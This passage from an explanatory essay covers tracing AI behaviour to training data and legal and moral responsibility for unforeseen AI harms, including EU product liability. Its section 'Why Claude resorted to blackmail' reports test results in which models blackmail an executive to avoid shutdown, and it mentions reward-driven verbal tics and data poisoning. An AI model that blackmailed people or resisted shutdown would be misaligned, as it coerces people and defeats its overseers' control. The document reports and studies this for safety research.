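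Stand-ins worked if they had the same general design as the real model. When the real model was GPT-2, a smaller relative scored 0.16, almost the same as GPT-2 itself (0.17). When the real model was an image classifier, a model of exactly the same design scored 0.32, but a larger model whose design differed more scored only 0.10. Training a stand-in to imitate the real model's outputs hardly helped.

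Even the best text score is far from 1, so the results from a good stand-in are limited mostly by the weakness of the method itself. The researchers also assumed that the outsider has the full training dataset, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models.

### A harmful habit traced to its data

Researchers have rarely traced a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted and then confirmed its cause. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this for the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. Before preference training, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterwards it often complied, but only if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The Allen Institute had published copies of the model from before and after preference training, so the researchers knew that the change had happened during that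 stage.

They traced it in four steps:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the earlier copy refused and the later copy answered.
2. They ran both replies to each request through the earlier copy and recorded its internal activity. Subtracting the activity for the refusal from the activity for the harmful answer, and averaging over all the requests, gave them a "probe" for the behaviour.
3. For each of the 378,000 pairs in the preference data, they subtracted the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the preferred one.
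4. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe.

In the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or sexually explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The researchers then changed the data and repeated the preference training to test whether these pairs had caused the model's behaviour or only resembled it.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
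|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

These results are strong evidence that the preference data caused most of the behaviour. They don't show which of the 30,000 pairs mattered, and over a third of the harmful answers remained after the researchers removed 8% of the dataset. The largest reduction depended on a record of which model had produced each answer. Once the probe existed, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language model that judged each pair. Those alternatives did better when the researchers removed few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. The model and its training data are public, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the experiment.

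This is harder with pretraining data. Matlin and colleagues describe a study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a small model to its pretraining documents. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. The scores used to rank the documents did not distinguish toxic passages from common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Targeting tokens worked better than removing whole documents. When Coalson's team discouraged the model from learning a selected 2% of tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

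### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the company's investigation into its models' odd habit of mentioning goblins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to check for those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and the habit persisted.

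Mentions of goblins became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found the first real clue to their cause. ChatGPT had an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. That is nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. If the cause had been a general fashion for goblins on the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT's responses.

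The team then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had given to the same task during training, some with goblins or gremlins and some without. The reward signal that stood out was one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures.

This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked mentions with and without those instructions during training and found that both grew by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, OpenAI used some of those answers as training examples, and the model then used the words even more. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further searching found raccoons,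 trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, and it had the same habit. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex telling the model to limit its use of such words.

The evidence for the reward's role is good, because OpenAI compared the scores it gave to different answers to the same tasks. The evidence for the feedback loop is more circumstantial. OpenAI did not report retraining a model without the reward, which would have been the direct test. Outsiders can count goblins in the models' answers. They can also measure the effect of Codex's anti-goblin instruction, because OpenAI published a command that removes it. They can't examine the reward scores or the fine-tuning data.

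This surprise came mostly from OpenAI's own reward and had little to do with third-party data. The model presumably learned from other people's writing that goblins suit a nerdy style, but the reward made it mention them habitually. OpenAI had the data, the reward scores and every version of the model, and the goblins were easy to notice, but it still took months to find the cause.

### Why Claude resorted to blackmail

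In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail in a fictional test. In one scenario, the model works for a company, reads in its emails that an executive is about to shut it down, and also learns that the executive is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for why Claude 4 models did this:

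- Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- The model had carried over bad habits from other training, such as training meant to improve its abilities.
- Safety training had not covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, but in the test the model acted on its own and used tools such as email.

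Several experiments support this. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. That would make sense if safety training had changed the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of an AI. The team also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, and it misbehaved less in the tests even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how the model should behave), reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

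Better safety examples also helped, some much more than others. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptations much like those in the tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on three million tokens of very different examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well.

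To test the other two explanations, the team put several versions of a smaller model through more reinforcement learning. The versions trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage, and even the version not trained on them improved. This is evidence against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail, because more safety training should then have made the model worse. It is weaker evidence against the idea that habits carried over from other training, because the team used only tasks aimed at harmlessness and did not test whether more training in, say, programming would have increased the blackmail.

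The experiments are also better evidence of how to prevent blackmail than of where it came from. Matlin and colleagues point out that a successful change to the training data doesn't confirm the explanation that inspired it. For example, stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail whatever its source.

Anthropic publicly claimed more than the experiments showed. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", and objects that the research is only loosely related to that claim. The Next Web ran the claim as a headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Kutasov and colleagues themselves wrote that the model "most likely" got its expectations about AI from science fiction. But the model could also have learned blackmail from stories about people who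 blackmail each other, or have continued a plot in which an affair and an imminent shutdown make blackmail the obvious next step.

The direct test would be to pretrain Claude again without the stories about evil AI. Tice and colleagues ran a similar test on small models, which made fewer misaligned choices when their training data lacked most text about AI, but Anthropic has not reported such an experiment with Claude. Outsiders can try the same kinds of scenario on any model they can query, change the AI's name, and repeat the story training on open models, but they can't examine Claude's pretraining corpus or its safety data. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other developers might get different results, and they call for replication across laboratories.

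An outsider could not tell from test scores alone whether Anthropic had found the right cause. When the company trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike those scenarios, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

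## Who is responsible for behaviour that nobody foresaw?

It may be unfair to blame anyone for a particular harmful answer that nobody could have predicted. But a company that releases a model knowing it will sometimes fail is responsible for taking that risk, and it may also owe the victim an explanation and compensation. It is harder to say what is owed by people further back in the supply chain, such as a dataset's makers, who may never learn that anyone trained a model on their work.

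Suppose a customer follows the garage chatbot's advice, the brakes fail and the van hits a cyclist. The cyclist may want someone to blame, meaning a person who did wrong and has no good excuse, but may also want an explanation and money to cover the injury. These are different kinds of responsibility, although people often confuse them. An engineer can have a duty to explain a decision even if it was reasonable. Under strict liability, a company can have a duty to compensate a victim even if nobody has shown that it was at fault.

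### The argument for a responsibility gap

People normally deserve blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. With ordinary products, the user or the manufacturer usually meets both conditions. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is at fault because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

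Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines don't fit this pattern. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own behaviour. One day an executive waits half an hour for it and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Similarly, a developer with a scaling law can forecast a model's average error but not a particular wrong answer.

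The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to prevent it.
2. Some of what a learning machine does depends on what it has learned, which neither its makers nor its users can sufficiently predict or control.
3. The machine can't take the blame, because it is not a moral agent.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

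Matthias left the third step implicit. He also thought that society would not give up these machines, because tasks such as traffic control are too complex for fixed programs. He concluded that morality and the law would have to find a way to deal with the gap.

A chatbot fits the argument less well than the lift in some respects. The lift keeps learning from its passengers after the sale, whereas a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between updates. Its developer can therefore test the same model that customers will use. The developer also chooses the training data, unlike the lift's manufacturer, who doesn't choose the passengers. But in both cases strangers help shape the machine's behaviour, and nobody can easily look inside to see what it has learned.

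### Four barriers to accountability

Sometimes a person is at fault but nobody answers for the harm. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that make this more likely when computers are involved: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) revised them for machine learning.

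The problem of many hands is that when many people contribute to a system, it is hard to say whose fault a failure was. In 1996, the contributors were mostly groups of programmers writing different parts of the software. Now one group may choose the data, another the training method and a third the final model. They may also start from a model that another company trained, which had many contributors of its own.

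Programmers have long excused bugs as unavoidable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even good models make errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that is right 94% of the time, as its developers promised. The developers could dismiss every missed tumour as an expected error, although they chose to release a system with that error rate.

What counts as unavoidable also changes as tools improve. When a new tool makes it easy to find a kind of error, failing to look for it starts to seem negligent. Chen and colleagues' forecasting system correctly predicts the side effects of fine-tuning about 70% of the time. That is probably not reliable enough to change what people expect of developers, but a much better system could.

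Treating the computer as a scapegoat means blaming the machine for what people decided. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. In machine learning, developers can also blame a failure on chance, since even changing the order of the training examples can noticeably alter how well a model detects tumours, for example. But the developers chose a training method that involves chance and decided which of the resulting models to release.

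Ownership without liability is the practice of claiming strong rights over software while using licence terms to deny responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues add that companies now cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out. Such secrecy matters particularly for training data, because a developer that keeps its data secret also controls much of the evidence that could show it was at fault.

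These barriers can be weakened. Cooper and colleagues point out that researchers blamed unfair discrimination on biased data and developed training methods to counteract the bias, when they could have accepted the discrimination as an unavoidable error of machine learning.

### Many hands in the data supply chain

The people who contribute to a model often work for different organisations that know little about one another. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each organisation can see. A company usually knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who those organisations deal with, but little beyond that.

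In the brake example, knowledge and control are divided roughly like this:

| Who | What they know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic | How they wrote the page | The page, but not copies that others have made |
| The dataset's makers | How they selected pages | Later versions of the dataset |
| The developer | How it trained and tested the model | The training data, the model and its release |
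| The garage chain | What customers use the chatbot for | The chatbot's instructions, and whether to offer it at all |
| The customer | Which van needs repairing | Whether to follow the advice |

Assessing the risk properly requires knowing both how the developer built the model and how customers use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that often nobody knows enough about both, or has enough control over both. The developer also has more power than the garage chain, which depends heavily on it. The developer has many other customers and can usually insist on its standard contract. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) adds that researchers have documented relatively few of these business relationships.

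*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that regulators divide responsibility by asking what information each party can pass on, who has an incentive to deal with a risk, who is best placed to deal with it, and what the parties' contracts can settle. If the garage chain can only send questions to a model on the developer's computers, only the developer can change the model or its training data. Brown would therefore give the developer most of the responsibility for risks that come from either. The garage chain would be better placed to supervise how its staff and customers use the answers.

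Concentrating responsibility on the developer also has a practical advantage. Hundreds of products may rely on one model, so an error in its training data can spread to all of them, and it is more efficient for the developer to fix it once. But giving people responsibility on paper doesn't mean they will act on it. Brown cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners who consistently acknowledged harms but thought dealing with them was somebody else's job.

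*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. These criteria often point to the developer, but they can conflict. For example, a dataset's makers may have contributed the page that caused the harm but had no knowledge of the product or control over it.

### Releasing an unpredictable model is a choice

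A developer can know that some of its model's answers will probably cause harm, even if it may not know which ones. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. She can't predict or control what it does, and it injures bystanders. Königs argues that she is still to blame because she should have taken more care.

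Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply similar reasoning to the manager of a car company. A manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough can be to blame for that decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that this reasoning is harder to apply to the technology's developers, who have less say over such decisions.

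Matthias accepts part of this reply in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers, but adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. The garage chain would find it harder to make that excuse, because it could simply link to the van manufacturer's brake manual.

This reply shows that someone is responsible for the decision to release a model, but not that the decision was wrong. A developer whose model passed 10,000 test conversations still can't rule out thousands of failures across 100 million uses. But releasing the model might be right if the chatbot's good advice prevents many more accidents than its bad advice causes.

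The reply also changes what developers are blamed for. Suppose ten developers release equally risky models after equally careful tests, and only one model injures anyone. If the blame is for taking the risk, all ten deserve the same amount, which may be none. That seems fair to the developers, but it leaves the injured person with nobody in particular to blame.

How much blame engineers deserve depends on how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a proposal by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame, and society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept some blameless accidents with AI too, if the risk is as low as technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable precautions for AI, and that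 engineers shouldn't decide this alone.

The answer will also change as researchers learn more. Graham and colleagues have reported that fine-tuning a model on 50 harmless-looking examples of workplace advice can change its politics. Before that, a company that fine-tuned a model on such examples had little reason to check for this effect, but now it has less excuse not to.

### Is there really a gap?

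*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) and *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) both deny that the gap exists. The second paper argues that some harms are nobody's fault, and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. It says the real problem is making sure that machines are built to an acceptable level of risk.

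Königs doesn't rule out responsibility gaps but asks those who believe in them to say when they occur. A machine's autonomy can't plausibly excuse carelessness or malice, so people who believe in these gaps would have to explain why it makes a difference to blame when everyone took proper care.

Königs sets aside the problem of many hands, but that problem is hard to separate from unpredictability when a model learns from third-party data. For example, Tülu 3's tendency to answer formally worded questions with computer code came from the way its developer had combined harmless datasets. If a similar tendency causes harm, the developer is the obvious candidate for blame. The developer can be blamed if ordinary testing would have revealed the tendency, but there may be nobody to blame if even careful testing would have missed it. Matthias would call the second case a responsibility gap, and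 Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call it a blameless harm. This disagreement is partly about words, and neither term settles who should explain the harm to the victim or compensate them.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four gaps:

- A culpability gap occurs when nobody deserves blame for a harm.
- A moral accountability gap occurs when people can't explain their own decisions, such as a doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis that nobody understands.
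- A public accountability gap occurs when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because a private contractor runs its software.
- An active responsibility gap occurs when people don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unwilling to fulfil it.

Separating them helps because they need different remedies. A tool that explains a model's diagnosis might help the doctor, but it wouldn't persuade a manager who thinks safety is someone else's job.

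As part of their solution, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems so that at least one person in the chain understands what the system can and can't do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A developer could appoint such a person, but no one could know everything in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so whether the proposal works depends on how much knowledge is enough.

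### Does it matter if nobody is to blame?

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps may not be much of a problem even if they exist. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that it makes no sense to speak of a responsibility gap that troubles nobody. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) goes further than Königs and welcomes some gaps, because handing a painful moral choice to a machine can spare people the psychological cost of making it. That might apply to deciding which patient to treat first, but giving a customer the wrong brake procedure involves no such choice.

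A more practical worry is that companies will take less care if they can escape blame. Compensation could reduce this problem, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful even if nobody will blame it. Königs distinguishes the moral duty to pay from blame. Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for those best placed to prevent the harm, so that victims don't bear the cost of what would otherwise look like bad luck.

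Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that compensation is enough. Rich companies can afford to pay, and a company that takes a serious risk without causing provable harm pays nothing. Compensation also doesn't give the victim an explanation. OpenAI published an account of why its models kept mentioning goblins, but it chose what to investigate and what to reveal. A duty to explain requires someone, such as a regulator, who can demand answers, judge them and impose consequences.

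Kiener (2022) asks whether people could close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. A developer could promise in advance to explain and pay for any harm its model causes, even if the developer was not at fault. This would help the cyclist only if the developer chose to make the promise and kept it.

### The dataset maker who never finds out

Suppose a student collects posts from car-repair forums and publishes them as a free dataset, with an honest note about where they came from. Three years later, a developer trains a model on the posts, and one of them contributes to the dangerous brake advice. The student never hears about the model or the accident.

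It would be hard to blame the student, who chose to publish the dataset but couldn't have assessed the risks of a product that didn't exist yet. The student also lost control of the data once other people had downloaded copies. A later correction might not reach those people because, as Brown notes, it is hard to keep track of users who can download something without telling its makers. But the student would deserve blame for carelessness or dishonesty at the time, such as hiding that many of the posts gave dangerous advice.

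Making the student pay for the cyclist's injury would also be unreasonable. The student earned nothing from the dataset and probably couldn't afford to pay, and the threat of such claims would discourage others from publishing data openly. A vendor that sells data to a developer is in a different position because it makes a profit, knows its customer and can agree on what to check in a contract.

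But the student could have corrected a known error before anyone copied it, which would have been much easier than correcting every model trained on it. It therefore still seems fair to expect the student to explain how they chose the posts and what problems they knew about. Even this can be difficult because, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, people who can't see far along a supply chain may not know who they will have to answer to, and so may not know what information to keep. The student recorded where the posts came from, but someone investigating the accident would also want to know whether anybody had checked the brake advice.

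## How does liability law handle a harm the developer did not foresee?

A developer can be liable for a harm it did not foresee. In a negligence claim, the injured person has to show that the developer was careless and that harm of that general kind was foreseeable, but not that anyone could have predicted the model's particular answer. In a product liability claim, the injured person has to show that the product was defective, whether or not anyone was careless. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, cover AI and help claimants who can't inspect a model, while US law is less settled.

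### Two kinds of claim

In English-speaking countries, a person who sues for negligence generally has to prove four things:

- The defendant owed them a duty to take care.
- The defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have.
- The breach caused the harm.
- The harm was of a foreseeable kind.

Courts usually interpret the last requirement generously. In the British case of *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left an open manhole in Edinburgh with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because it was foreseeable that a lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, a developer that knows its model sometimes gives wrong medical answers can foresee that one of them may injure somebody. It doesn't have to foresee the particular drug, patient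 or wording.

Unpredictability causes claimants more trouble when they try to prove breach and causation. Suppose a developer ran 10,000 test conversations and the claimant argues that it should have run 20,000. If the model fails once in 100,000 conversations, the extra tests had only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. Civil courts normally require proof that the breach more likely than not caused the harm, so the claimant would probably lose even if the developer had been careless. The claimant would do better to argue that the developer should have run a different test, aimed at the kind of question on which the model failed.

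Foreseeability becomes an obstacle to liability when the kind of harm is unexpected. Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on honest adverts for food supplements made it push back less against users' delusions. A company that had done this before anyone published such results could plausibly argue that psychiatric harm was not a foreseeable result of the fine-tuning.

Product liability depends less on foreseeability because the court judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct. In many US states, however, a claimant who alleges a defective design often has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In the EU, the main question is whether the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect.

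### One piece of bad advice, four defendants

Suppose a German pharmacy chain launches a chatbot under its own brand in 2027. A customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain, and the chatbot says yes. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious internal bleeding, and the customer ends up in hospital.

Four organisations had a part in this. A dataset maker published a free collection of posts from health forums. A developer trained a general-purpose model on those posts and much else. A software firm fine-tuned the model on friendly, reassuring answers to patients, and the pharmacy chain put the result on its website.

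The dataset maker, the developer, the software firm and the pharmacy chain can each blame someone else. The dataset maker never offered anyone medical advice. The developer's tests found no problem, and the software firm changed the model afterwards. The software firm's examples never mentioned ibuprofen, so it blames the original training data. The pharmacy chain bought the chatbot from specialists and had no way to inspect it.

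| Defendant | What the customer would have to prove in negligence | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset maker | It owed a duty to people harmed by other companies' products, chose the posts carelessly, and those posts contributed to the answer | The dataset is public, but only the developer knows how it used the posts |
| Developer | Reasonable tests or safeguards would have prevented the answer | The developer has the training data, test results and saved versions of the model |
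| Software firm | It should have tested drug advice after fine-tuning, and doing so would have prevented the answer | The firm has its own examples and tests, but may not have the original training data |
| Pharmacy chain | A careful pharmacy would have restricted the chatbot or checked its advice | The chain has the chatbot's instructions and perhaps a log of the conversation |

The pharmacy chain may be the easiest to sue for negligence, although it knows least about the model. Pharmacists know that warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, and the chain could have set up the chatbot to refer such questions to staff. The customer can make that argument without evidence about the training data. The claim against the dataset maker is the weakest. It requires an unusually broad duty of care, and it may also fail on causation if the model would have learned the same advice from other pages.

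Even the pharmacy chain's records may not be enough to reconstruct what happened. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the full prompt or any documents the system retrieved. If the developer has since replaced the model, the customer can't put the question to the original model again.

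### The same case under the new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's phone or on a company's servers, and classes the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The customer must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

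Because the harm came from words, the pharmacy chain could first argue that the chatbot's answer is information, not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An Austrian newspaper column had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. The new directive likewise excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The customer would reply that the defective product is the software that produced the answer. That seems the better reading, because the directive expressly covers AI systems and recognises that software can cause damage when it runs, but the courts have yet to decide.

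If the customer is right, at least three of the four organisations could be liable. The pharmacy chain presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the chatbot. The developer made a component, and if the developer is based outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. The software firm counts as a manufacturer if it developed the finished chatbot or substantially modified the model. Unless a product safety rule sets a different test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment and also creates or increases a hazard.

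The software firm could escape liability as a modifier by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product it did not affect. That rule is sensible for someone who replaces the brakes on a van, but it is hard to apply to a model because fine-tuning can change behaviour on subjects missing from the fine-tuning data. The firm would need to show that the original model gave the same bad advice, which it could test if the developer had kept a copy of it.

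The developer could try to prove that the defect probably arose after it supplied the model. This defence doesn't cover software within the developer's control, including modifications by others that the developer has authorised. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has probably authorised its customers' modifications. A developer that published the weights and can no longer change customers' copies has a stronger argument. If it released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, the directive doesn't apply to it, but still applies to a company that builds the model into a commercial product.

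The dataset maker is probably not liable, because forum posts are information and the collection was free. A vendor that sold a dataset to the developer would face a greater risk of liability. A component can be intangible, so a customer might argue that the dataset was a defective component of the model. The exclusion for information makes this argument difficult, but no court has ruled on it.

Under the directive, a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes does not make an otherwise defective product safe, and licence terms can't exclude liability to an injured person. The manufacturer also does not owe less because a third party contributed to the harm, for instance by poisoning the training data. But the customer's compensation can fall if they were partly at fault, perhaps for ignoring a pharmacist's warning.

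### Getting hold of the evidence

A customer who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document, so secrecy is not an automatic reason to refuse. The directive also envisages that a defendant may have to compile or classify material into a new document, which matters when the raw evidence is a training corpus that nobody could read.

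These disclosure rules apply only to the parties in the case. If the customer sues only the pharmacy chain, separate national rules determine whether the developer must disclose anything, which gives the customer a reason to sue the developer too. But a court can't make the developer disclose records that never existed, or say which page its model learned about ibuprofen from if the developer doesn't know.

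The customer may not need to know, because judges must presume some of the missing facts in certain situations:

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
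| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last of these presumptions could matter most for AI. The directive gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes proof difficult. In the warfarin case, the customer could show that the advice contradicted standard medical guidance and that internal bleeding is a typical result of following it. The defendants can rebut any of the presumptions, for example with evidence that the bleeding had already begun.

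The customer must therefore show that the defective chatbot caused the injury, but doesn't have to trace the injury to a particular training document. This spares the customer much of the difficulty of tracing model behaviour back to data, though the companies may still need to do so when they argue over who should bear the cost. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can collect the whole amount from any one of them. A pharmacy chain that paid €60,000 could then try to recover some of it from the developer or the software firm. Whether it succeeds will depend on national law, the companies' contracts and what they can prove about where the defect came from. The directive also lets a very small software firm and the business it supplies agree in advance that the business won't try to recover money from the firm.

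### A defect that nobody could have discovered

A defendant can still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. This "development risk defence" is the part of the directive most favourable to developers of unpredictable models, but it is narrower than it may sound.

The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance of published research. Under the directive, the relevant time can also extend beyond the product's release, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers publish a new test six months after release, a developer that can still update its chatbot may have to take that test into account. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a developer that could have found the bad drug advice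 can't use the defence merely because it can't explain why the model gave that advice.

Liability may depend on how broadly a court describes the defect. If the defect is "told this customer that ibuprofen was safe", perhaps no test would have revealed it in advance. If it is "sometimes approves dangerous combinations of drugs", the developer could have tested for it using a list of known drug interactions and a few thousand questions. The broader description seems more sensible, because a bottle manufacturer doesn't escape liability for an explosion by showing that it couldn't have known which bottle would explode.

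Developers would have a better case if researchers had not yet discovered that a kind of failure was possible. Before the work on subliminal learning in 2025, a company had little reason to suspect that filtered lists of numbers could pass on another model's misalignment. But ordinary tests of the finished model might still have revealed the misalignment. The directive's preamble also discusses products that keep learning after release. A company that builds a product that can start behaving unexpectedly is still meant to be liable for any harm that results. It is unclear how judges will reconcile this with the defence, particularly for chatbots whose weights stay fixed between updates.

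Countries can also remove the defence, within limits. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists nine countries that have chosen to keep the defence, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law leaves it out, as Finnish law already did. A chatbot's developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same harm.

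### Which countries are ready?

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and many governments were late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported, less than four months before the 9 December deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, confirms that it covers apps, software and AI from 9 December. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament. An injured person in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on older national law,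 at least for a while.

National laws also differ, even though the directive mostly forbids countries from making their rules stricter or more lenient. Finland and Sweden have proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for some presumptions, and Reed Smith thinks the courts may have to examine this change. Countries also differ on what courts can order defendants to disclose, which could decide a case about a training corpus. Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to create new documents from existing information, whereas according to Freeman and colleagues, Finnish judges could only control how the defendant presents evidence it already has.

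The new rules apply only to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026, so an unchanged older chatbot stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. Substantially modifying it later can bring it under the new rules, and Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that an update may do so too. Developers often change their models, so this exception could cover many products.

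### The law that the EU withdrew

The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. A woman defamed by a chatbot, or a man rejected by a hiring model because of his race, would have to sue under another law.

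In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people whose losses fall outside product liability. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but they would have had access to evidence about high-risk AI systems, and courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, so these people still depend on national rules, often with little help in getting evidence from a developer.

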